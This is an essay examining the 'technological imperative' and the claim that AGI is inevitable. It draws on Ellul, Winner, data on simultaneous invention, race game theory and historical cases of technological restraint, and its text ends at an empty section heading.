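# The technological imperative and the claim that AGI is inevitable

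## What does the technological imperative say, and who said it?

The technological imperative is the thesis that "what can be made will be made". This wording, the best known, is attributed to Dennis Gabor (1900–1979), a Hungarian-British physicist who won the Nobel Prize for inventing holography and also wrote popular books about the future. Philosophers and critics of technology have argued over the thesis since the 1950s.

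It is unclear whether Gabor believed the formula. It circulates in secondary writing, but its place in his own books is unconfirmed, and without the surrounding passage nobody can tell whether he was stating a law or criticizing a habit. The lines people do quote from his books lean toward criticism. In *Inventing the Future* (1963), as quoted in the essay *Invent the Future* (2019), Gabor wrote that "the future cannot be predicted, but futures can be invented", and that inventions keep widening the range of possible futures, good and evil. A short notice of the book in the journal *Management Decision*, *Inventing the Future* (1971), presents him as holding that how people shape their surroundings is largely a matter of free choice. In *Innovations* (1970), as quoted in Today in Science History's *Dennis Gabor Quotes*, he called repairing the damage of yesterday's technology the most urgent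 task of today's. The German philosopher Hans Lenk (1981), in *Herausforderung der Ethik durch technologische Macht*, credits him with the principle that planners should leave later generations as much freedom to decide as possible, which is hard to reconcile with a belief that every feasible thing is bound to appear. It is therefore safest to use the formula as a label for the thesis and leave open whether Gabor agreed with it.

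The formula is also vague. "Can be made" might mean that no law of nature forbids the thing, that engineers know how to build it, or that somebody can also afford it and wants it. The thesis is sweeping and probably false under the first meaning, but close to a truism under the last. The formula also gives no date for "will", so when a critic points to a feasible machine that nobody has built, a defender can always answer that it is too early to tell.

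### Ought, must and will

People have used the phrase "technological imperative" for more than Gabor's formula. The planner Hasan Ozbekhan titled a paper "The Triumph of Technology: 'Can' Implies 'Ought'", reversing the old ethical maxim that "ought" implies "can" (nobody has a duty to do the impossible). The paper came out as System Development Corporation's *The triumph of technology* (1967), and later writers cite a 1968 version. According to the abstract of a reprint, *The Triumph of Technology*, planners should establish norms first and then assess feasibility in light of them, which would free policy from mere expediency.

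Later discussion that refers back to Ozbekhan separates three claims: that the possible ought to be done, that it must be done, and that it will be done. A doctor acts on the "ought" reading when they keep a dying patient on a machine because the machine exists and feel that switching it off would be a failure of duty. The "must" reading concerns operational requirements, the things people have to supply before a technology they have already chosen can work. For example, a city that uses electricity for light and heat must have power stations. The "will" reading is a prediction, such as when commentators announced that the information technology revolution was on its way and that the public's job was to learn to cope with it.

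These three senses are easy to confuse. The French politician and anthropologist Jacques Soustelle said of the atomic bomb that since it was possible, it was necessary, and "necessary" there could mean any of them. But they call for different kinds of argument. Moral reasons count against an "ought", and a list of feasible things that nobody built counts against a "will". Neither counts against the other claim, since people often fail to do what they should. A person can also hold one of these two claims without the other. The mathematician John von Neumann wrote, with some alarm, that people find technological possibilities irresistible, so he accepted something like the prediction without welcoming it. A researcher may think that somebody ought to develop a vaccine for a rare disease and expect that nobody will pay for it.

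The "ought" reading still partly explains why the "will" reading might be true, because if enough engineers feel that a feasible thing ought to exist, one of them is likely to build it. The standard example of this feeling is the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer's description of a hydrogen bomb design as "technically sweet".

### Ellul's theory of self-augmentation

The French historian and sociologist Jacques Ellul (1912–1994) gave the prediction its fullest theory in a 1954 book, published in English in 1964 as *The Technological Society*. The New Atlantis' *Confronting the Technological Society* quotes his definition of what he called technique, "the totality of methods rationally arrived at and having absolute efficiency". He applied the term to everything people do, so it covers standardised school tests and financial modelling as well as machines. One of the seven characteristics he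 gave technique is self-augmentation, which means that technique grows out of earlier technique and individual choice plays little part.

Technology grows by recombination. An advance in one field supplies parts for others, as the internal combustion engine did for the car and the submarine, and each of those becomes a part in turn. Ellul described this growth as geometric. One reason may be that possible combinations multiply faster than techniques do. Ten techniques make 45 possible pairs and twenty make 190, though most of these are useless. Because the parts already exist, the individual inventor hardly matters. Ellul wrote that at a late enough stage, "whoever attacked the problem would find the solution."

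Langdon Winner, an American political theorist, went through this argument in *Autonomous Technology* (1977) and reduced it to three conditions:

- people everywhere are willing to seek out and use technical innovations;
- every technical field has an organised social system for producing them;
- existing techniques supply the material for new combinations.

If all three hold, technique is certain to expand rapidly. Each invention then reaches a point when its arrival is virtually inevitable, though Winner adds that it is not absolutely so. Ellul took as evidence for this that two or more people often invent the same device independently at about the same time.

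Ellul's claim is narrower than it sounds, because it concerns the whole ensemble of techniques. He allowed that any single technique may well face barriers that stop it. *From Technological Autonomy to Technological Bluff* (Hanks and Hanks, 2015) gives the example of the personal computer revolution, which did not have to centre on San Jose, California, but was part of a larger tendency that was not accidental. So even a reader who accepts the entire theory can conclude only that technique in general will go on growing, not that any particular machine will appear.

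The other restriction is a condition. Ellul told his American readers that things will go as he describes "if man does not pull himself together and assert himself", or if some other decisive and unforeseeable event does not intervene. This makes the forecast conditional on human passivity. Ellul thought passivity very likely, and much of his book reads as though it were certain, but he did not think people were incapable of anything else.

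Winner objected that Ellul treats science and technique as one thing, although science is a way of knowing, technology is a kind of practice, and the two remain largely separate. He also thought Ellul made discovery too orderly, a steady accumulation of results, when historians of science have found turmoil, conflict and abrupt changes of direction. His third objection was that Ellul ignores the step from invention to use. In antiquity, Hero of Alexandria built a working steam device and a wheeled cart that ran on wooden rails, but the steam device remained a toy and the cart was used only to wheel gods onto the stage in plays. Winner also suggested that Ellul may have assumed his conclusion. Following the sociologist Émile Durkheim, Ellul studied society as a reality separate from the individuals in it, and someone who leaves individual decisions out of the description will not find that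 they make a difference.

These objections do not all weaken the theory equally. If discovery is disorderly, its dates and sequence are hard to predict, but it may still produce every feasible technology eventually. The gap between invention and use matters more, because it separates two claims in Gabor's formula. The claim that somebody will build a prototype of every feasible device is much weaker than the claim that every feasible device will enter general use. The theory is probably most vulnerable in the first of its three conditions, universal willingness to innovate. A society that decided to leave a technology alone would be withdrawing that willingness, so the theory cannot rule out such a decision. Winner thought that most critics were quibbling over details and avoiding Ellul's central concern, which was to see technical development as a whole. He also wrote that none of it makes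 outcomes inevitable in an absolute sense.

Textbooks usually describe Ellul as a technological determinist, someone who thinks that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. This view combines a claim about where technologies come from with a claim about what they do to society, and the technological imperative belongs with the first. The anthropologist Leslie White held a strong version of the second, in which technology forms the bottom layer of a culture and determines the social system and the philosophy above it. The usual objection is that nobody can isolate the effect of technology from that of other causes, such as climate, religion, markets and politics, especially when those causes also shape the technology.

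A case that Winner took from the anthropologist Pertti Pelto shows that one of the two claims can be true without the other. In the 1960s the Skolt Sámi, reindeer herders in northern Finland, chose to adopt snowmobiles to make herding faster, and could then do the annual roundup in a single operation. They stopped herding at close quarters in winter, and the tame animals went wild. The herds shrank, possibly because being chased by snowmobiles strained pregnant females, and families who could not afford the machines gave up herding. Within a few years a very equal society became an unequal one. Nobody chose these enormous effects, but nothing in the story suggests that the Skolts had to buy the machines.

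### What a technology needs once people have chosen it

The economist John Kenneth Galbraith used "imperative" in a different sense when he wrote of the "imperatives of technology" in *The New Industrial State* (1967). He meant what advanced production requires. It lengthens the time between starting a task and finishing it, ties up more capital, and commits that capital to one product. It also needs specialists and an organisation to coordinate them. A company that has spent years and a great deal of money before selling anything cannot comfortably leave prices and demand to the market, so it plans by advertising to secure customers and buying up suppliers to secure materials. Galbraith thought the same technical problems had pushed Soviet industry toward similar planning, despite its opposite ideology.

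This argument assumes an industrial system that already exists and makes complicated products. It does not imply that every feasible product will reach the market. If anything, it suggests the opposite, because a company facing long lead times and high costs has to pass over most of what its engineers could make.

Winner generalised the idea and kept the name "technological imperative." His definition is that "technologies are structures whose conditions of operation demand the restructuring of their environments." He divides those conditions into instrumental ones, the other devices and organisations a technology needs in order to run, and economic ones, the supplies it uses up. The car needs factories, repair shops, fuel and highways. Heart transplants created a shortage of donor hearts. The reasoning is that anyone who wants a result and has chosen a technology to achieve it must also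 provide what that technology needs to work.

Those further means require others in turn. The historian David Landes described the industrial revolution this way. Textile machinery raised the demand for coal and steam engines, building the engines and machines took iron, making iron took more coal, and moving all of it called for railways and steamships, which used still more iron and coal. Hardly anyone who installed an early spinning machine intended to bring about railways. Winner argues that people often learn what a technology requires only after they have committed themselves to it, when their lives may depend on it. Once a society relies on electricity for cooking, heating and work, it must build the power stations, and anyone who objects looks malicious or mad.

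According to Gabor's formula, people will make cars if they can, while Winner's is that people who have chosen cars need roads. A society that could make cars but never did would be a counterexample to Gabor's formula but not to Winner's. A society can also escape an operational requirement by giving up the technology that needs it, though this gets harder with every adjustment the society has made. Hanks and Hanks compare the process to a ratchet. For instance, once people live in scattered single-family houses far from shops and work, some kinds of transport make sense, but an underground railway no longer does.

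The ideas overlap when a chosen technology needs something that doesn't exist yet, because the need gives people a reason to invent it. This explains much of the momentum that Ellul saw. But it is still a reason that people act on, and they have it because of an earlier choice.

### Unstoppable and freely chosen

Winner found it odd that scholars and ordinary people describe technical change as an irresistible force that moves forward by itself, but also as the work of inventors, investors and governments who decide at each step what to do. Often the same writer does both. The economist Clark Kerr thought it had become futile to argue against industrialisation in general. The political scientist David Apter treated modernisation as a process within which governments "must act", but also defined being modern as seeing life in terms of alternatives and choices.

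The usual way around the paradox is to say that people choose within limits set by history, so they can decide how to industrialise but not whether to. Critics such as Ellul replied that this freedom amounts to choosing the next step in a direction already fixed. But these critics did not resolve the paradox either, since they granted that people could assert themselves and only observed that people were not doing so. Winner's own account was closer to drift, in which many separate decisions, each made for narrow reasons, add up to a result that nobody decided on. He thought that people put up with this because they expect the surprises to be good on balance.

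He also noticed that some students of modernisation described the process as inevitable and then asked how to speed it up. This is not strictly a contradiction, since people might still hasten or delay an inevitable outcome. But the question is at least a sign that they think human effort affects the result, and perhaps that they call it inevitable partly to recruit that effort.

### The claim about AGI

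Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks. The inevitability claim is that AGI will be built whatever any person, company or government decides. It applies the "will be done" reading to a single technology. Anyone who derives it from Gabor's formula must also assume that AGI can be made, and that the formula holds without exceptions or at least holds for AGI.

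The claim that AGI is inevitable is different from the view that people ought to build it, which some who believe the claim reject with horror. It is also different from the observation that AI systems already in use need chips, data centres and power stations, which is an operational requirement of the kind Winner describes. Ellul's theory does not establish that AGI is inevitable, because it concerns technique as a whole and depends on people failing to assert themselves.

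The claim that AGI is inevitable is also stronger than a confident forecast. A forecaster might put the chance of AGI at 95 per cent because she expects governments to let the companies carry on. This is a prediction about what people will decide, so she can consistently add that they could stop it. Someone who claims AGI is inevitable has to deny that they could.

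## Does what can be invented always get invented?

People who answer yes usually argue that inventions depend on earlier ones, and that once the parts exist, many people can take the next step, so somebody soon does. This argument applies Ellul's reasoning about self-augmentation to individual technologies.

The fullest argument that AI's development is inevitable comes from Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*. They hold that humanity will develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order" whatever anyone chooses now, because physical constraints and economic incentives have already fixed the course. They compare humanity to a stream that barriers can delay but cannot keep from reaching the valley floor. The technology they call inevitable is AI that does entire jobs without people, which is close to AGI but also covers physical work.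 The three founded Mechanize, a company that sells automation and aims to automate all jobs, and the essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs. Their commercial interest is a reason to check the evidence carefully, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

Much of Barnett and colleagues' evidence is simultaneous invention. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered that they could smelt aluminium by dissolving aluminium oxide in molten cryolite and running a current through it. On 14 February 1876 lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones. Barnett and colleagues add that the Aztecs and the Spanish, after more than 10,000 years apart, both had irrigation, street grids, the number zero, currency, and a monarch with tax officials. Their AI example is the language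 model GPT-4. They estimate from the chip maker Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train such a model first existed around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.

The anthropologist A. L. Kroeber made a similar argument decades earlier. As Winner reports in *Autonomous Technology*, Kroeber found that two or more people had independently arrived at the telegraph, the telephone, photography and the periodic law of the elements at about the same time. He concluded that it makes no difference to society whether Bell or Gray finishes the telephone in 1876 or someone else does in 1878. But Kroeber claimed only that an invention follows from the state of a particular culture, a condition that the Mechanize essay mostly drops. He denied that the telephone had been destined for 1876 since the beginning of time. If a culture changed so that people no longer wanted an invention, his theory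 would predict a different result.

### How often inventors coincide

*Are Inventions Inevitable?* (Ogburn and Thomas, 1922) listed 148 inventions and discoveries that more than one person had made independently. By 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton had counted 261, and he thought that discoveries made only once were the exceptions that needed explaining.

Such lists show that coincidences happen, but they give no rate, because the people who compile them don't count the inventions that only one person made. The economist Matt Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, looked for studies that count both. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2 per cent said somebody had already beaten them to their current project, which suggests a risk of about 2.5 per cent over a whole project. In structural biology, where researchers deposit finished protein models in a confidential database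 before they publish, separate teams had independently worked out 2.9 per cent of the proteins. US patent disputes over who invented something first imply a rate of only about 0.02 per cent. Clancy then supposed that if a researcher drops an idea, somebody else has a 2 to 3 per cent chance of publishing it each year. At that rate, the chance that nobody publishes it within 20 years is 54 to 67 per cent.

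Brian Potter, who writes about the history of technology, found a far higher rate in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025). Using a Wikipedia timeline, he examined about 190 major inventions from 1800 to 1970. For 105 of them (55 per cent) he found more than one serious attempt or workable description, and for 72 (38 per cent) more than one success or near-success. Some of these were judgment calls. Potter was unsure, for example, whether Gray had tried to develop a telephone or had only described one. Independence is also hard to establish. Thomas Hancock, who looks like a second inventor of vulcanised rubber, apparently began by taking apart a sample of Charles Goodyear's.

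The two sets of figures are consistent if important problems attract more people, which Clancy thinks they do. The most popular cluster of proteins drew almost 50 times as many submissions as the median one. If the yearly chance of rediscovery is 10 per cent, the chance that an idea stays undiscovered for 20 years drops to 12 per cent. So there are probably plenty of people who would find a big idea if its first discoverer hadn't, but few who would find the details. Plenty of people can see in advance that AGI would be important, and many are already working on it, so the argument from discovery is stronger for AGI than for most inventions.

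### Inventions that came late or never

These lists contain only things that somebody invented. They would look the same even if people had left half of all feasible inventions unmade.

A rough calculation shows how many feasible inventions could go unmade. Suppose that inventors hit on each feasible invention independently and at random, and that the average number of inventors is the same for all. If 38 per cent of the inventions that anyone made had more than one inventor, as Potter found, that average has to be about 0.9, and about 41 per cent of feasible inventions would have had no inventor. The true share is probably lower, since a first success makes other people stop trying and so hides some repeats, and some of the missing inventions would come later. But the same data that make simultaneous invention look normal are compatible with many feasible inventions going unmade. Kevin Kelly,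 a writer who believes that technology's broad course is inevitable, concedes in *Progression of the Inevitable* that a convincing proof would require running history again and getting the same result each time.

Delays are easier to study. In a 2026 essay that (Roughly) Daily quotes at length, Potter had the AI model Claude estimate when each of 166 inventions first became possible. Ninety per cent, including all 60 made after 1900, appeared within 50 years of becoming straightforward to make, and more than half appeared within ten. By a looser standard, 30 appeared more than a century after they first became plausible, and eight appeared more than a thousand years after. Potter warns that the dates are an AI's best guesses. Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026) counts the aeroplane as nearly on time, since engines were light enough by about 1880 and the Wright brothers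 flew in 1903, but puts the stethoscope, general anaesthesia and reinforced concrete very far behind their time.

Anaesthesia is the most interesting of these, because its usefulness was obvious. Potter suggests that people were reluctant to tinker with medicine, and with good reason: the Japanese surgeon Hanaoka Seishu crippled his mother and blinded his wife while perfecting the dose. Dangerous experiments can apparently delay a feasible and badly wanted invention for a long time. Still, nearly all the long delays ended before 1900, and research has since become a large organised profession.

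The Aztec comparison is weaker than the modern evidence. Luke Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, points out that people in Mesoamerica put wheels on children's toys but never on carts, even though the Maya built a raised road more than sixty miles long. Some historians blame the lack of draught animals, to which Drago answers that people could have pushed barrows. Defenders of the Mechanize view can reply that Mexico has plenty of wheels now. Drago calls this unfalsifiable, and adds that a technology arriving from elsewhere is not the same as a society inventing it. (He also has a product to sell, since he co-founded Workshop Labs, which builds AI meant to help workers compete with automation.)

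Convergence also leaves timing and design open. Barnett and colleagues themselves note that scribes wrote on clay in Mesopotamia, papyrus in Egypt and bark paper in Mesoamerica. Carl Gustaf de Laval built a steam turbine in 1882, and Charles Parsons built a different type in 1884. If two societies are both bound to build AGI, one might still build it decades later than the other, or in a form that people understand better and control more easily. Critics of the Mechanize essay have argued that even one generation's delay could be very valuable for this reason. Some go further and argue that small accidents compound, so histories diverge. That seems right about dates and designs, but it gives little reason to think a very useful machine would never appear.

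Drago objects mainly to the idea of a fixed order. People can deliberately speed up one technology relative to another, a strategy called differential technological development. Governments subsidised solar and wind power for years before either could compete with coal. AI may be another example. Google published its research on the transformer, the design behind today's language models, when secrecy might have been more profitable, and OpenAI began as a non-profit with donors who expected no return. On this account, the short gap before GPT-4 depended partly on choices that people could have made differently.

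Drago also notices that the essay's claim narrows as it goes on, from technologies in general to only those that bring quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages. The narrower claim is more plausible, but it depends on competition between states and firms, and simultaneous invention does little to support it.

### Can AGI be made?

The argument from discovery doesn't apply to impossible things, so it needs the premise that AGI can be made. In *Making AI Inevitable*, the political scientists Fisher and Severini (2025) examine what people assume when they accept or reject that premise. They call the believers "transformationalists" and divide both believers and sceptics into strong and weak camps. Strong believers, such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil, treat the transformation as certain, and weak believers treat it as likely. Weak sceptics also make long-range forecasts but expect growth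 to level off, while strong sceptics doubt that anyone can make such forecasts.

Fisher and Severini argue that the camps differ over three questions that science cannot settle. The first is whether intelligence can exist outside biology, and whether people could recognise it. The second is how far ahead a technological forecast can sensibly reach. The third is whether innovation will keep accelerating or will slow as each advance runs into harder bottlenecks. On this, they cite economists who estimated that research productivity halves about every 13 years. A believer needs favourable answers to all three questions, and must be certain of them to believe strongly.

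This list is probably too demanding for AGI as defined here. The philosopher John Searle's objection is that a machine running a program would not really understand anything, but a machine could match people at nearly all intellectual tasks whether or not it understood them. AGI also requires only that AI research get far enough before it stalls, not that technology as a whole accelerate forever.

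The debate has also moved since January 2025. Fisher and Severini cite the economist Daron Acemoglu's worry that AI trained on human behaviour will not do better than humans where there is no good information about the desired outcome. By late 2026 AI systems had proved theorems that no mathematician had been able to prove. Proofs can be checked, so this doesn't refute Acemoglu, and the same systems still fall short of good professionals at much ordinary work. But it is now hard to argue that AI can only imitate. It is reasonable to think that AGI is feasible, though present methods may not achieve it at a price anybody will pay.

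Fisher and Severini also suggest that believing the claim can help make it true. Companies and governments that think AGI is coming have a strong motive to get it first, and their spending brings it closer. If AGI arrives this way, it will have depended on decisions, contrary to the claim that it is inevitable.

### What "eventually" requires

A more careful version of the thesis, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's technological completion conjecture, drops the claim that inventions will come soon. According to the conjecture, if scientific and technological development does not effectively cease, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. It covers capabilities, such as flight, not particular devices. Because it is conditional, a civilisation that stopped developing technology would not be a counterexample.

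If a technology has some chance of being invented each year, it will eventually be invented, as the conjecture claims, provided that the chance does not fall too quickly. Suppose a technology has a 5 per cent chance of being built in any year in which nobody has built it yet. If that chance stays constant, the probability that somebody builds it within 50 years is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 per cent. The probability is lower if the yearly chance halves every decade, to 2.5 per cent in the second, 1.25 per cent in the third, and so on.

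| Years elapsed | Constant 5% a year | 5% a year, halving every decade |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 40% |
| 20 | 64% | 54% |
| 50 | 92% | 63% |
| 100 | 99% | 64% |
| No limit | 100% | 64% |

In the second case there is some chance every year, forever, yet a 36 per cent chance that nobody ever builds the thing. The probability reaches 100 per cent only if the sum of the yearly chances grows without limit. Chances that shrink very slowly can meet this condition, but the wait may be extremely long. If the chance were 5 per cent in the first year, half of that in the second, a third of that 5 per cent in the third and so on, the probability that someone had built it would take longer than the age of the universe to reach 90 per cent.

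The claim that a technology will eventually be invented therefore assumes that the chance of inventing it each year does not fall, or at least not quickly. That chance might fall because people find a good substitute, because the experts retire without training successors, or because people get used to a ban. It might also rise, as we would expect for AGI, since cheaper chips and better methods let more people try. Anyone who wanted to prevent AGI permanently would have to offset that rise for as long as people could do research. This is a serious difficulty for a permanent ban, but less so for a delay. People still have some control over the yearly chance, because it depends on how much they spend and what governments allow.

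### "If we don't do it, somebody else will"

The replaceability argument is a personal form of the argument from discovery, and people use it to argue that holding back changes nothing. Winner found an example in the memoirs of the physicist Werner Heisenberg. In August 1945 the Allies were holding Heisenberg and other German scientists prisoner when news came of the atomic bomb on Hiroshima. Otto Hahn, who had discovered uranium fission, was so shaken that the others feared he would harm himself. Heisenberg recalled arguing that the individual scientist is replaceable. He said Poincaré or Lorentz might have found relativity if Einstein had not, and Fermi or Joliot might have found fission "a few years later" if Hahn had not. He concluded that Hahn was no more responsible than anyone else who might have made the discovery.

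But a delay of a few years could have mattered a great deal. Hahn found fission at the end of 1938. If fission had been discovered three years later, the United States would probably not have had a bomb to drop in August 1945. Heisenberg's argument shows at most that somebody would have discovered fission eventually, not that Hahn's work made no difference.

In 1947 Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and animals, thought that scientists who suppressed their work would only leave it to "the most irresponsible and most venal of our engineers". This gives conscientious people a reason to stay in the field, but anyone can use the same reason. Several competing laboratories can each claim to be the responsible one that must not leave the work to the others, though most of them must be wrong.

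The pull of a "technically sweet" design helps explain why replacements turn up. Oppenheimer testified in 1954 that one could argue against the 1949 hydrogen bomb programme, partly because it made little technical sense, but not against the 1951 design. Moral objections apparently had more force while the design looked poor, so the decision was more open in 1949 than in 1951.

Replaceability depends on how many others could do the work. A single chemist is replaceable when thousands have the same training and cheap equipment. Only a few firms and governments can afford to train the strongest AI models, and Drago argues that very few researchers can advance the state of the art, citing reports that Meta offered one of them a billion dollars. Suppose three firms each have an independent 50 per cent chance of building AGI within ten years. The chance that at least one succeeds is 87.5 per cent,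 which falls to 75 per cent if one firm withdraws and 50 per cent if two do. The real effect of one withdrawal could be smaller, because staff and investors would move to the remaining firms, or larger, because the others would lose a leading firm's results to learn from. Either way, it would matter far more than the withdrawal of one chemist among thousands. This difference may shrink as costs fall and more people can afford methods that only a few can afford today.

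Even perfect replaceability would not settle who is responsible. A guard who tortures a prisoner is still to blame even if a colleague was ready to take over, though the colleague's readiness affects how much refusing would have helped the prisoner. Drago makes a similar point when he compares "the incentives made me do it" to "I was just following orders". Someone who judges acts only by their consequences may argue that an act which changes nothing does no harm, but they must apply the same test to benefits. Barnett and colleagues want to hasten full automation to bring medical cures sooner. If their work does bring the cures sooner, it also hastens whatever harm automation causes, and they are responsible for both.

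## Can rivals leave a useful technology unbuilt?

Competition is the other main reason to think that people cannot leave a useful technology alone. A technology gives its users an advantage, such as cheaper goods or better weapons. Those who refuse it lose customers, territory or influence to those who accept it. The losers then copy the winners, fall under their control or go out of business. So the technology spreads, even if nearly everyone would prefer that nobody had it.

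The political scientist Allan Dafoe called this mechanism military–economic adaptationism in his 2015 paper "On Technological Determinism". He also argued that people who stress human choice and those who stress technology's own momentum can both be right, at different scales. Studying one invention up close reveals arguments, accidents and decisions, even if whole societies converge when compared over centuries. Competition can produce both patterns, because a group may refuse a technology for years before the refusal harms it.

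The pressure to build a useful technology is strongest when the advantage is large and quick, rivals are near enough to exploit it, and losing is ruinous. It is weak for a group with no serious rivals or with a powerful ally to protect it. Matthijs Maas's *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) lists Japan's 250-year ban on firearms as a case of technological restraint. Guns never vanished completely, but a country at peace and nearly closed to foreigners lost little by neglecting them. American warships arrived in 1853, and within a few decades Japan had a modern army.

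This mechanism explains a technology's spread better than its first appearance, since a machine that doesn't exist puts nobody at a disadvantage. But people also react to machines they expect their rivals to build. The United States began its atomic bomb project largely because physicists feared a German bomb, and continued it after Allied investigators found in late 1944 that Germany was nowhere near having one. A race can apparently start and continue without a serious competitor. The historian Alex Roland, discussed in Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), compares a military technology to an open door that people decide whether to go through, and adds that those who want to go through may pay others to open it.

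### When each rival builds whatever the other does

Suppose two rivals, A and B, each decide whether to build a technology. The payoffs below are invented, with A's first in each pair. The right-hand column subtracts 2 from both payoffs if anyone builds, because the technology might cause a disaster that hurts everyone.

| Decisions | Competition only | With a shared expected loss of 2 |
|---|---|---|
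| Both hold back | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| A builds, B holds back | 4, 0 | 2, −2 |
| A holds back, B builds | 0, 4 | −2, 2 |
| Both build | 1, 1 | −1, −1 |

If competition is the only factor, A does better by building whether B holds back (4 instead of 3) or builds (1 instead of 0). The same is true for B. So both build and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if neither had built. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

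Verification can make rivals better off keeping an agreement not to build. Suppose inspectors have a probability *q* of catching a cheat early enough for the other side to build too. A rival that cheats then gets 4 if undetected and 1 if caught, or 4 − 3*q* on average, which is less than the 3 from keeping the agreement whenever *q* is above one third. Inspectors can therefore miss many cheats, as long as they catch enough of them early. The required *q* rises with the payoff from building alone. If that payoff were 20 instead of 4, *q* would have to exceed about 89 per cent.

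Shared fear also changes the choice. In the right-hand column, A should hold back if B does (3 instead of 2), but should still build if B builds (−1 instead of −2). Neither side wants to build first, and each mainly needs assurance that the other won't. If a second project added more than 1 to the expected loss, A should hold back even if B builds. All this assumes that both sides believe in the danger. A rival who doesn't still faces the payoffs in the middle column and will build.

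### Technologies that nobody built

A counterexample to the claim that rivals always build must be a technology that was feasible, that somebody stood to gain from, and that stayed unbuilt for a stated time. The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, from the research group AI Impacts, uses a stricter test and includes only cases where people held back because of harms that would not directly affect them. That restriction is useful for studying how ethical concern can outweigh incentives. Gabor's formula covers selfish motives too, though, so a technology that people dropped to save money would also count against it.

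Human cloning comes close to meeting all three conditions. After Scottish researchers cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996, President Clinton stopped federal funding for human cloning and many other governments took similar steps. Karpf's *The myth of technological inevitability* collects the predictions that followed. The physicist Richard Seed wrote in 1998: "Cloning is inevitable. If I don't do it, someone else will." In February 2001 the magazine WIRED announced on its cover that someone would clone a human within 12 months. Nobody has produced a verified cloned baby since.

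Karpf argues that nobody has cloned a person because lone geniuses don't do this kind of science. Dolly took 277 attempts. A university team that tried to clone a person in secret would have had to deceive its ethics board for years, and every member would have risked their career. He adds that private investors rarely pay for research this uncertain. The example is weaker than it looks, because Dolly did not prove that human cloning was feasible. Better evidence came in 2013, when scientists derived stem cells from cloned human embryos, and in 2018, when a Chinese laboratory cloned monkeys. So people have probably left a feasible technology unbuilt for about a decade rather than three, and few people wanted it.

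Solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, could be worth much more. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* puts the possible benefit at $1–10 trillion a year and the cost at $1–10 billion. Scientists have known of the idea since the 1970s, yet nobody has deployed it at scale. Researchers mostly avoided the subject until 2006, when the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo. The number of papers then grew more than twentyfold in two years. Opponents have stopped even small experiments, partly by arguing that nobody has shown the method to be safe, although it is hard to show this without experiments.

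But no company could collect those trillions, since everyone on Earth would share the cooler climate. The same problem affects another AI Impacts case, trials that deliberately infect volunteers to test vaccines. Such trials might have brought Covid vaccines more than a month sooner and saved many thousands of lives, but the manufacturers would have captured little of that value. AI Impacts considers this the biggest reason to doubt that its cases show strong resistance to temptation.

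### Technologies that some built and others refused

Nuclear weapons are the standard example of a technology race, but governments abandoned most of the roughly 31 to 38 weapons programmes that Maas counts as undertaken or considered. Sweden stopped before it had a bomb. South Africa built six and dismantled them around 1990. Japan and Germany could make nuclear weapons but haven't, though American protection gives both a substitute. Nine states have nuclear weapons today. This history is evidence against the view that competition forces every capable state to build. It doesn't show that the world could have avoided the bomb altogether, and the claim that AGI is inevitable requires only that one developer will build it.

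A weapon that one country gives up can also be taken up later by a rival. Maas's list of weapons that the United States declined to pursue includes cruise missiles powered by nuclear ramjets, which the country stopped developing in 1964. Russia announced a nuclear-powered cruise missile in 2018 and said in 2025 that it had flown one for 15 hours. Edward Teller's design for a 10-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, is still unbuilt, but it is hard to see what anyone would gain from building it.

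Countries have made different choices about nuclear power. Italy gave it up after a 1987 referendum, and Germany closed its last reactors in 2023, while France gets most of its electricity from it. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates that some countries lose $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year by refusing nuclear power. Because fewer plants were built, people learned less about how to build them cheaply, and the continued expense became another reason not to build them. Restraint can therefore lower the chance that anyone builds a technology in a given year, but it isn't permanent. In 2025, Italy's government drafted a law to bring nuclear power back.

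Heritable genome editing makes changes to an embryo's genes that later generations inherit. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had made the first gene-edited twins. Foong (2025) recounts in *The Likely Future of Heritable Human Genome Editing* that China then changed its law and He spent three years in jail. A near-universal taboo did not stop one scientist, so the technology does not meet the third condition. Still, the punishment and the outcry seem to have kept others from following him for years.

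That restraint is now under commercial pressure. Undark (2026) describes three start-ups that hope to edit embryos for pregnancies, one of which, Manhattan Genomics, closed in March 2026. *Designer Baby Companies Are in Turmoil* reports that its co-founder, Cathy Tie, said she wanted to start another company and move faster. *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026) reports that by September she was running Origin Genomics in New York, which was testing its method on cells. A rival, Preventive, has $30 million from backers including OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. American law forbids making a baby this way, and a reporter told KQED that Preventive was considering the United Arab Emirates, where embryo editing is legal.

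Scientists are trying to keep heritable human genome editing from being used. ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025) repeats a call by three professional and industry bodies for a ten-year moratorium and rejects the claim that the technology is ready. After a Columbia University laboratory reported more precise editing of human embryos in 2026, Knoepfler's *New human embryo editing advances require tough conversations on ethical boundaries* (2026) supported such laboratory work but asked for at least a temporary moratorium on using it to make babies. If one of the companies succeeds abroad, its success will have required the kind of rogue project that people predicted for cloning, as well as investors and a friendly jurisdiction.

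### Pauses, secret programmes and controls that failed

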